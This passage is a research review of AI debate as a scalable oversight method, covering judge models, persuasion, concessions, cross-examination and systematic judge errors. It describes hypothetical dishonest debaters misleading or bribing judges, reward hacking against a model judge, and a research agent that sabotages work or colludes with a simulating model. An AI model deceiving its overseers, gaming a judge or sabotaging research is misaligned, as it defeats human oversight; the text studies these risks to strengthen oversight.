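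A dishonest debater can also waste the judge's patience. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a used car is safe. Bob replies, also truthfully, that the manufacturer recalled this model for faulty brakes, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the car is safe falls sharply. Alice has to use a turn to show that a garage replaced the brakes. The judge's estimate returns to where it was, but Alice has lost a turn she needed for her main case. If each such point takes Bob one turn to make and Alice several to answer, the debate may end before she has said anything else.

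Debate does better when each fact is separate evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. The judge can then multiply the odds by a fixed factor for each fact. Each debater's best plan is to present the strongest facts for their side, and the order of speaking no longer matters. Short debates can still go wrong. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a car is reliable. One fact multiplies the odds by eight, and five others each halve them. All six together give odds of 8 to 32, or a 20 percent chance that the car is reliable. After one turn each, the odds are 8 to 2, or 80 percent. After five turns each, the estimate is correct. The error depends on how much more evidence one side has left unsaid than the other, so a short debate favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong facts.

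If the debaters present their strongest facts first, the buyer can limit the possible damage, because each later fact must be weaker than the one before. The buyer can stop once the losing debater's remaining turns could not change the winner. Kovařík and Carey derive a similar guarantee for debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it, the error after N turns each is at most

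L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where L is the most that the answer could vary between worlds and the brackets mean rounding down. After 16 turns each, the error is at most a sixteenth of L, even though the debaters may have left most features untouched.

This judge's main weakness is naivety. The judge treats each revealed feature as if it had turned up by chance, ignoring that a debater with an interest in the verdict selected it. In the first example, Bob would have shown a 0 if there had been one. A judge who took this into account would infer that all three features are 1, whereas the naive judge puts the probability of that at only 25 or 50 percent. The same reasoning would not help when the question is whether the total is odd or even, because no single feature favours either side.

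The model also makes the favorable assumption that the judge's prior is correct. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing how badly debate fails with a biased prior, but leave this for later work. Researchers would have to measure a real judge's prior, as Carro and colleagues did by asking judges for their opinions before each debate. The model doesn't include the judge's goals. The judge forms an estimate, which automatically determines the rewards.

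### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

In feature debate, the designer knows how the judge thinks and predicts the verdict. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead infer a person's values from their feedback. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to learn to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. Using this approval directly as a reward would teach the hand to hover in front of the ball. If the designers know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, they can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

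A human belief model has four parts:

- **Ω, the feature set**, lists the properties that the person cares about.
- **Λ, the ontology**, gives the degree to which each feature is really present in each possible course of behaviour.
- **E, the feature belief function**, gives the degree to which the person believes each feature is present after a given observation.
- **V, the space of valid reward objects**, contains the values that the person might hold. Each reward object R assigns every feature a weight, which is positive if the person likes the feature and negative if not.

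The true worth of a course of behaviour is the sum of its real feature strengths, each multiplied by its weight in R. The person's feedback is the same sum, but uses the strengths the person believes the features have. Since R is the same in both, designers who know the four parts can solve for R from the feedback and then apply it to what really happened.

Lang and Forré illustrate the method with a child who rates four stories and sees the features of each story correctly.

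| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

From stories 2 and 4, the designers can infer that the child gives non-linear plots a weight of 2 and moral lessons a weight of −1. They can then use story 1 to infer a weight of −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 to infer a weight of 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much the child would like any other story with known features. If the designers already knew that a child's weight for scariness is always the opposite of the weight for moral lessons, they could record this in the space V and do without story 3.

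The method can fail when the evaluator never notices something important. Suppose a programmer rates four blocks of code, one of which contains a security vulnerability that the programmer misses. The ratings fit a person who dislikes vulnerabilities, but they fit a person who likes them equally well, because the programmer never rated any code while believing it to be vulnerable. A system trained on the wrong reading could learn to write vulnerable code on purpose. Lang and Forré call the set of differences that the feedback cannot settle the ambiguity:

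Amb = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E, the kernel of E, contains every change to the weights that would leave all of the person's feedback the same. The belief model is complete if none of the changes in ker E that V allows would alter the true worth of the behaviour. The feedback then determines the person's values as far as they matter to that worth.

In the programming example, one more block of code removes the ambiguity if the programmer notices the vulnerability in it, even if they still miss the one in the earlier block. The belief model records that the programmer thought the earlier block was safe, so the designers don't mistake the high rating for approval of a vulnerability. An evaluator therefore has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time, but doesn't need to understand everything.

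All of this requires knowing the belief model, but nobody has a full list of the features that a person cares about, let alone the person's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore propose replacing the unknown true model with a richer one that covers it. Model A covers model B if, for every set of values in B, A contains a set of values that gives every behaviour the same true worth and every observation the same feedback. A covering model can express everything that the true model can, but it may also express values that the person could not hold. Its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's, so the feedback may not determine a single answer. If the covering model is complete, however, it recovers the right values even though nobody knows the true model.

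A small example shows the trade-off. A robot hand moves around a grid of four squares, one of which contains a button. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button, whichever way up the scene is, but sees the grid only from below and so can't distinguish a scene from its upside-down mirror image. A model that allows any values covers this evaluator, but it can't exclude someone who likes a press in one scene and dislikes it equally in the mirror image, because that person's values for the two scenes would cancel out in every observation. Restricting V to values that are the same for mirror images removes this ambiguity.

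Lang and Forré propose getting a covering model in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model in place of the human evaluator's features. Other research suggests that simple linear formulas can translate such representations into human concepts. Designers might imitate the evaluator's blind spots by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary and have not tested them.

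The proposal faces the same difficulty that made oversight necessary, because designers need a source that can identify which features are really present to fill in Λ. If one feature is whether a proof is correct, the AI model has to represent the correctness of proofs that no human can check. Lang and Forré assume a model capable of this. Even with such a model, the designers would have to imitate human ignorance accurately. Whether anyone can settle such a belief model before a debate begins is a separate question.

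The framework concerns feedback on AI behaviour in general, so it needs some adaptation for debate. Lang and Forré classify debate as amplified oversight, which tries to improve the evaluator's judgement instead of interpreting a poor judgement correctly. In a debate, the observation would be the transcript and the feedback would be the verdict. The designers would then treat a verdict for Alice's answer as approval only of the merits the judge believed it had. If Alice's figures came from a small trial but the judge believed it was a large one, the designers would learn that the judge values large trials and would not reward Alice for the deception.

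However, debate makes the belief function harder to specify. Lang and Forré treat E as a fixed function from observations to beliefs and do not model how one argument changes the effect of the next. In debate, the observations come from two systems trying to influence those beliefs. A description of how a judge reads ordinary transcripts may become inaccurate once the debaters learn to write unusual ones. A verdict also contains less information than a rating, because it only shows which debater the judge preferred.

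### Predicting which arguments will persuade

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a discussion as a graph, with arguments as points and arrows from each argument to those it attacks. Much of the research is about which arguments a rational person should accept. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) instead study which arguments a particular person will find convincing. They built a program to change a user's mind and gave it a model of the user's beliefs and concerns.

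Beliefs and concerns can differ independently. Two students who worry about their weight may both refuse to give up smoking, one because she believes quitting would make her lose too much weight and the other because he believes it would make him gain too much. They share a concern but need different replies because their beliefs differ. A street fundraiser for a hospital may meet two people who both believe that donations pay for cancer research and hearing equipment. If one is a professor, the fundraiser might guess that research matters more to that person and mention it first.

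The belief part of the model assigns a probability to every possible set of arguments that the user might accept. The belief in a single argument A is the total probability of all the sets that contain A:

P(A) = Σ P(X), over every set X that contains A

A value above 0.5 means that the user believes the argument to some degree, and a value below 0.5 means disbelief. The program has no such values for a new user, so it draws them from the range of answers other people have given. For example, when people rated the argument that everyone should help pay for universities because universities benefit the whole economy, a large group answered around the middle of the scale and a smaller group answered at the extremes.

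During the dialogue, the program predicts how each exchange will change the user's beliefs. Suppose the user believes the program's proposal to degree 0.8, their own objection to degree 0.6, and the program's reply to degree 0.7.

1. The objection reduces belief in the proposal to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32.
2. The reply reduces belief in the objection to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18.
3. Because the objection has fallen to 0.5 or below, the proposal recovers part of the remaining distance to 1. The new belief is 0.32 + (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.32), or about 0.88.

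The result is odd, because the user now believes the proposal more than before anyone objected to it. Hadoux and colleagues wanted a defended argument to recover only partly, and in their worked example with these numbers it ends at 0.71. They get this figure by letting the objection recover to 0.43 before the last step, although their stated rule doesn't allow an argument to recover while the user still believes the reply to it. The rule is meant to predict what people do, so choosing between the two versions would require data on people's beliefs. Hadoux and colleagues say other updating rules would fit their framework equally well.

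The concern part of the model labels each argument with the topics it touches, such as student finances, education or fairness, and ranks those topics by how much the user cares about them. An argument scores well if no other argument available to the program addressed a topic the user cares about more. The program multiplies this concern score by the user's predicted final belief in the program's main claim, so a dialogue with a concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8 scores 0.6 overall. Before each reply, the program simulates 1,000 ways the conversation might continue and chooses the reply that leads to the best results.

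Hadoux and colleagues tested the program on whether British universities should continue to charge students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments and recruited separate groups online to supply the data for the model. Eighty people rated their belief in each argument, at least 40 labelled its concerns, and 110 ranked the concerns by importance. The last group also answered questions about personality and background, so that the program could estimate a new user's priorities from a short questionnaire.

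In the main experiment, participants gave their opinion of the fees on a scale from −3 to 3. The program then argued for the opposite side. Participants chose their objections from a menu, which included an option to disagree for an unlisted reason. For 126 participants the program chose its replies using the model, and for 119 it chose at random from the available counterarguments. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

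| | Replies chosen with the model | Replies chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average change towards the program's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Participants who moved towards the program's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Participants who did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Participants who moved away | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average change when the program answered every objection | 0.165 | 0.203 |

The change was statistically significant only for the group whose replies came from the model. Hadoux and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring arguments to the listener helps, though they call the effect modest. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because their tests compare opinions before and after within each group, and a significant change in only one group doesn't establish a difference between the groups. The averages differ by only 0.023 on a scale six points long. In the dialogues where the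 program answered every objection, random replies produced the larger average change. An earlier experiment with 100 participants, which Hadoux and colleagues summarise, found that choosing replies by the user's concerns was more persuasive than choosing them at random. The 2021 program combined beliefs and concerns, so its results can't show how much either contributed.

The dialogues in which the program answered every objection may matter more for debate than the comparison between the two groups. By the standard rules of computational argumentation, the program won these dialogues because it defeated every argument against its claim, yet the participants hardly changed their minds. A protocol that declares a debater the winner for refuting every attack may therefore poorly predict what a person will believe afterwards. The comparison with debate is imperfect because these participants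 were defending their own opinions on a political question, while a debate judge listens to two other parties and should have no side to defend.

AI debate protocols mostly do not use these models. Kovařík and Carey say argument graphs seem less relevant to their purpose because this literature takes the arguments and their connections as given, whereas they want to know how arguments relate to the world they describe. The literature also focuses on reasoning in which people can withdraw their claims. Hadoux and colleagues' program also differs from debate in purpose. It tries to maximise a score that includes the listener's beliefs and concerns but not whether the claim is true, and it will argue for either side of the fees question.

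Like that program, a debater rewarded only for winning verdicts has good reason to learn what the judge already believes and cares about, whether or not its designers supply a model of the judge. Persuadee models may therefore be more useful for predicting how debaters will exploit a judge than for deciding how a judge should reason. To predict exploitation, they would need to predict human reactions much better than the 2021 results suggest they do.

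### Does the judge want the truth?

Most debate protocols assume that the judge does not act for personal gain. In the complexity results, the judge is an algorithm or an oracle and has no goals. In feature debate, the judge reports its estimate. Kovařík and Carey say that they do not analyse the human judge in detail, but they recommend treating the judge as a fixed setting of the game instead of a player. Changing the judge then changes which arguments are legal, when the debate ends and how the rewards work.

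The reason for this choice is mathematical. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Debaters who argue optimally therefore know the expected reward for any pair of answers before the argument begins, and the designer can analyse the choice of answers separately from the argument. If the judge were a third player with separate interests, this result would no longer apply. A debater could then gain by making a deal with the judge, and the designer would have to consider every such deal before predicting which answer wins.

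There is also the practical reason that designers usually have more control over the judge than over the debaters. They can choose people who have no stake in the question, pay them for accuracy and compare their verdicts with those of others. It makes sense to start with the harder problem of how a judge who wants the truth could find it with the help of two systems that may not have that goal.

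Some of the judge's goals can also be built into the question. When someone asks which restaurant to visit, Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring the error of each answer by how dissatisfied that person would be there. The correct answer then depends on the person's tastes, so a judge who wants the truth will take them into account. This works less well for their example of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, because someone has to decide whose benefit counts and how much. If the designer leaves this open, two judges who both want the truth can hear the same debate, agree on every fact and give opposite verdicts.

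The more serious objection is that debaters can appeal directly to the judge's interests. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might resort to bribery or coercion. The debater doesn't need to be able to keep its promise or carry out its threat, as long as the judge believes it can, and a judge may find it hard to tell what a far more knowledgeable system could do. A model of the judge that contains only beliefs cannot represent a bribe, because a bribe changes the verdict without changing what the judge thinks is true, so a proof that relies on such a model gives no protection against bribery.

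Designers can't easily tell from verdicts alone whether the assumption holds. A judge who approves code with a security vulnerability may have missed the vulnerability or may not care about it. Lang and Forré's framework can distinguish these cases, but only if the designers already know what the judge believed and the judge gave sincere feedback. A judge who noticed the vulnerability but approved the code in return for a favour would look the same as one who missed it. The designers might respond by giving the other debater more time to explain the vulnerability, which would help only the judge who missed it.

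## How do debates use what the judge is willing to concede?

A debater can support a claim only with other claims, and the judge can ask for a reason for each of those. The argument can stop only when it reaches a claim the judge accepts without further support. The judge's own knowledge enters the debate through these concessions. Two debaters may know everything about a tax dispute, but if the judge won't accept that any bank statement is genuine, they have no accepted facts from which to argue.

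### A ledger with eight entries

A tennis club's ledger has eight entries for the year, each with a receipt. The true amounts, in pounds, are 12, 7, 30, 10, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which add up to 120. Alice claims that the club spent £130, and Bob disputes it. Both have seen every receipt, but the judge has time to look at only one. The debate proceeds by halving, as in the prime-counting game.

| Stage | Alice's claim | Bob disputes | The judge accepts |
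|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The eight entries total £130 | £130 | The year's spending is the sum of the eight entries |
| First split | Entries 1–4 total £59, entries 5–8 total £71 | £71 | 59 + 71 = 130 |
| Second split | Entries 5–6 total £27, entries 7–8 total £44 | £44 | 27 + 44 = 71 |
| Third split | Entry 7 is £24, entry 8 is £20 | £24 | 24 + 20 = 44 |
| Check | None | None | The receipt for entry 7 is genuine and is for £14 |

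Alice loses, although the judge has accepted only a definition, three additions and one receipt. The judge hasn't accepted any of the subtotals and still doesn't know what the club spent. The receipt proves that Alice misstated entry 7, which an honest debater would have had no reason to do. It doesn't prove that £130 is wrong, because she might have understated another entry by £10.

The judge has to take more on trust when Alice wins. If the receipt had been for £24, the judge would have accepted the total of £130 after checking only that amount. The judge would have accepted the other three amounts (£59, £27 and £20) because Bob, who knew the true amounts and wanted to win, chose to dispute something else.

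How far the argument has to go depends on what the judge already accepts. A judge who had paid the last four bills could have rejected the £71 after the first split. A judge who suspected the treasurer of forging receipts would need a further argument, perhaps from the club's bank records, and the argument could stop there only if the judge accepted those records.

A judge can also accept a statement with more or less confidence. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics problems, some had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded. They found that a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a final statement to favour the honest side, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. If a conclusion needs 30 independent statements and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, the judge should be only 74 percent sure of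 the conclusion. At 96 percent each, that falls to 29 percent.

### What a concession costs

Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, Bob can start by giving the same answer as Alice instead of defending a falsehood. Once the arguments begin, a debater who switches to a new argument or leaves an exposed flaw unanswered loses. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they designed the rule for fully trained debaters, who they assume would already be using the best arguments available.

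Michael and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so neither could concede the question itself. Their protocol instead has the judge disclose their beliefs, starting with a probability for each answer and any initial thoughts before the debaters speak. On later turns, the judge updates these probabilities, which the debaters can see, and may ask questions, explain how they understand the debate so far, or tell a debater what it still needs to prove. This lets an honest debater concentrate on what the judge still doubts, but it also lets a dishonest one see which mistaken beliefs to encourage.

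They also relaxed the rule about exposed flaws. They did not tell judges to punish every revealed lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge can't always tell whether someone lied. Judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied on purpose, believing it would help.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set out a more formal procedure, which they developed at OpenAI in 2019 by running debates between people.

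1. Each debater supports their side with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to the other's claims, or to the way the claims fit together.
3. A debater who receives an objection either cedes it or challenges it. A ceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge compares the two sides of the final round.

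The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so if both agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true. The judge can then decide the debate by catching one debater in a lie, without weighing two whole cases against each other. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for optimal play as long as the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They worry that it may matter in training, because a debater who lies a little less than before might get no reward for improving.

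How the judge should interpret a ceded objection is less clear. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume, if the debaters ceded every objection, that each one would probably have proved valid. They were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong, for reasons like this one. Suppose that Alice has a 95 percent chance of winning if she cedes an objection and an 80 percent chance of defeating it if she challenges it. She should cede it, even though the judge would probably have rejected it. The right inference depends on when debaters choose to cede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

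By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules so that a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose which point to pursue next. If neither debater would give up any, the debate ended. They wanted to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever. They also added a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round supported. Without it, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, and the honest debater would have no false claim to dispute. The question lets a judge accept each claim but still reject the conclusion.

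### Agreeing to words with two meanings

The OpenAI debates used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

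Stricter formats made the debaters focus on particular claims, but this exposed another problem. The sentence a judge concedes may have more than one meaning. In the ledger debate, suppose the entries are in date order and the fourth, for £10, is the only one from June. Alice says that the club spent £59 from January to June and £71 from June to December. The judge accepts that 59 + 71 = 130. If Bob disputes the first figure, Alice includes the June payment in the first half, and if he disputes the second, she includes it in the second half. The receipts support her either way. Each figure is correct on some reading, but their sum counts the June payment twice.

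A debater in one of the physics debates used the same trick, arguing that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill over, but that displacement doesn't increase. Because "the iceberg" could mean either, the debater could use whichever meaning suited the objection.

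When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also refer to a volume or to the effect of a weight, and to displaced water or displaced air. A debater had 250 characters to explain these distinctions to a judge who had never studied the subject. The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters had no room to be precise either.

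### Questioning an earlier copy

The remedy was to save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate, and quote its answers to the judge. In the ledger debate, Bob asks the saved copy of Alice which half of the year includes the June payment.

- If she says the first half, the £71 is false, and he disputes it.
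- If she says the second half, the £59 is false, and he disputes that instead.
- If she says both, the two halves overlap, and he objects to adding them together.

The saved copy of Alice can't choose the most convenient answer because she doesn't know which figure Bob will dispute. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

A debater may ask the copy the same question about ten times and quote any answer. If the copy gives each of two answers half the time, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2 percent, so Bob can almost always show the judge a contradiction. The same rule can hurt an honest debater who occasionally makes a mistake. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, at least one of ten will be wrong almost 10 percent of the time, and a dishonest opponent could quote only that one.

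In the complexity analogy, questioning a copy of a debater raises the limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Such a proof is too long for a transcript, but if a saved copy of Alice answers consistently, she is as committed to the proof as if she had written it out. Bob can ask the copy for any single symbol and lead the judge to one faulty step, much as he does when Alice writes out every value in a circuit. This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers.

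The experimental evidence is weaker. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave worked examples and did not measure accuracy. They also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium, because each debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and Christiano later listed cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity, but it did not solve obfuscated arguments, because a saved copy of a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can answer every question consistently without revealing it.

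People can't replicate this procedure, because nobody can restore a person to the moment before they heard an objection. In one substitute, if Bob gave an answer that surprised Alice, they went back to his original statement, he settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, since a debater who was losing could keep going back forever.

The other substitute used teams of two. Bob's partner would leave the room, return knowing only the debate up to the disputed statement, and answer the same question as Bob. Alice's partner would then guess which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess would win the debate for Alice's team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it. A commenter on their post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning would have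 a reason to demand the test.

### Commitment stores

Philosophers who study dialogue track what people have accepted more directly. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin gave each participant a commitment store, a public list of statements that the person has to stand by, whether or not they believe them. Each statement a participant makes goes into their own store, and also into the listener's unless the listener promptly denies it, declines to commit to it or asks for a reason. A participant can withdraw a statement by saying they are no longer committed to it, and can ask the other to resolve a contradiction between two commitments.

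Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguish an assertion, which the speaker must defend if challenged, from a concession, which the speaker lets the other side use but doesn't have to defend. They also consider how freely people should be allowed to withdraw commitments. Someone who withdraws a statement may have to withdraw others that imply it. In the ledger debate, if Alice withdraws the £71 total but keeps its two parts, £27 and £44, Bob can object that she is still committed to the total.

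The rules of Barnes and colleagues give debaters something similar, because ceded objections become part of a debater's argument and claims accepted by both sides count as true. But the rules don't include a way to take back a ceded objection or a list of what the judge has accepted. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a judge could move from 70 percent to 30 percent without identifying which statement caused the change. A list of what the judge had accepted would let a debater point out that a likely verdict contradicts something on it. The list could also do harm if concessions were hard to withdraw, because debaters would then try to win careless ones early.

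A written list would not resolve ambiguity by itself. "June to December comes to £71" would look the same in Alice's store on either reading, so Bob would still need to ask her what she meant. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from 2026, recommends borrowing rules from the formats of competitive human debate.

### Letting the experts concede to each other

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two AI systems, called consultants, can change their answers. Each first answers a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every conflict, says which side has the stronger argument on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns. The aim is for them to agree or to narrow their dispute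 to a crux, a single premise or step that explains the disagreement. A weaker model then judges the result.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which neither side could concede. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, and kept only questions that exactly one consultant had answered correctly. These are the average accuracies:

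| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

The paper reports a 12.9% improvement over debate, meaning that accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points, or about 26% in relative terms. The gain was 4.3 points for one pair of consultants and 21.3 for the other. The debates were also a weak comparison, since their judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two answers.

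The judge contributed very little. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the consultants ended up agreeing in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The judge had a dispute to settle in only 12 cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a crux is easier to judge than a full debate. More than a third of the final answers were wrong, nearly always because the consultants had agreed on a wrong answer.

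Always trusting the more accurate consultant would have been slightly more accurate, at 64.6 percent. But disagreement resolution did more than favour the stronger model. When Jiang and colleagues selected questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, it still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with average accuracy of about 59 percent against 42. The advantage depended on having a weak judge. For one pair of consultants, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average from disagreement resolution, while stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate.

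Jiang and colleagues also prove that their method beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. The proof uses β, the average squared gap between a consultant's confidence in the correct answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the consultant ends on that answer and 0 if not. Both consultants end on the correct answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. The experiment counted "high" confidence as 75 percent, so even a consultant that was always right and highly confident would have β = 0.0625. That guarantees only 50 percent, so the case for the method rests on the measured results.

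Those results come from consultants that were instructed to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow this instruction, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both their method and debate. They did not train any models with the method. If a training process rewarded Alice for getting her £130 accepted, she would have no reason to give way, and a cooperative Bob might eventually adopt her figure. The judge would then see two experts agree and might never look at a receipt.

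## What happens when the judge makes systematic errors?

In the ledger debate, Alice lost because the judge read one receipt correctly. Suppose this judge reliably mistakes the shopkeeper's handwritten 1 for a 2. The £14 receipt now seems to support Alice's claim of £24, and she wins. Checking the receipt again wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake. A debater who trained against this judge could learn to place her false amounts wherever a receipt contains a 1, without knowing why it worked.

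Random errors do much less damage in training than systematic ones. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20 percent of debates, an honest debater still wins the other 80 percent, so training still favours honesty. If the judge has the same overall error rate but all the mistakes fall on one kind of question, dishonest debaters can win every debate of that kind.

Models can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. In an experiment on maths problems with known answers, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained directly on a language-model judge's scores learned reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly). Training with debate reduced the problem. But an opponent has to convince the same judge who makes the error, so some errors may survive any amount of debate.

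### The good-human-input assumption

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument makes four main claims:

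1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input. They assume that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

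Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the argument for debate relies on an imagined process, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated judge at the end of every path. Running M would take far too much computation, but debate might reach nearly the same answers by following a single path. If debate matches M closely and M's answers are mostly true, the agent learns to give mostly true answers. The argument therefore has to assume that judges are not systematically wrong at the ends of the paths. If they are, debate could match M perfectly and still teach the agent falsehoods.

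The first and third claims could remain true after such a failure. The debaters would have reached an equilibrium, and continued training would keep them there, but the equilibrium would reward whatever the judge gets wrong. The fourth claim would no longer be supported. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions in a run of 1,000, an agent with a 1 percent error rate makes about ten errors, which is too few, while one with a 10 percent error rate makes about 100, which is more than enough.

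Repeating the debate wouldn't fix systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it only 0.03 percent of the time. But if the judge can't recognise that kind of flaw at all, the paper passes all five.

Buhl and colleagues divide the assumption into two parts. Human judgement must have limited systematic error, and so must the model that simulates it. They suggest testing the first part with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly, and where the answers aren't known, researchers can look only for biases they already know about. No one knows how small the error has to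 be, either. On the second part, they worry most that the simulating model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

The safety case limits the agent to research questions without value judgements, where human judges are expected to show less moral and emotional bias but still make reasoning errors. Good human input is also expected to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

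### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, gave the assumption a mathematical form in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He represents the judge as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, H might answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" 80 percent of the time. Repeating a question doesn't remove a systematic error, so a procedure that can only ask H questions has to avoid the error by asking a different question.

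Designers may know about some errors in advance and can handle those separately, for instance by giving the judge a calculator. Irving's assumption covers the rest:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ

Here μ is a probability distribution that gives how often each question comes up. The assumption limits how many errors there are, but not where they occur. He wants an assumption about people that is plausible from the start, testable by experiment and usable in a proof.

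Irving then proposes a change to the rules for a debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it.

1. Bob chooses a classifier, R, which marks every possible question as accepted or rejected.
2. R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

This gives Bob just enough power to cancel out the judge's errors. Suppose Alice's statement is false and her case succeeds only because the judge makes mistakes. Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge never erred, and Alice loses.

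A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true statement. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument for her statement survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can reverse the judge's answers to 100 of them. Alice claims, truthfully, that most letters to a council support a new bridge. All 201 letters are in favour, and the judge would answer one question about each. Bob can reverse 100 of those answers, but the remaining 101 are still a majority, so Alice wins. If she relies instead on a single question about whether an engineer's report is sound, Bob can reverse that answer and she loses, however good the report is.

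The prover-estimator protocol also needed arguments that tolerate error, but there the errors were small doubts spread across all the subclaims. Here an opponent can choose a few answers and reverse them completely, so an honest Alice needs a highly redundant argument. Many good arguments have very little redundancy. For example, a mathematical proof in which each step depends on the last would tolerate neither kind of error.

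Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then reject only groups of questions that he can describe efficiently, and the judge's errors might not form such a group. Irving suspects that something useful would still hold, but he says he isn't confident.

### One percent of which questions?

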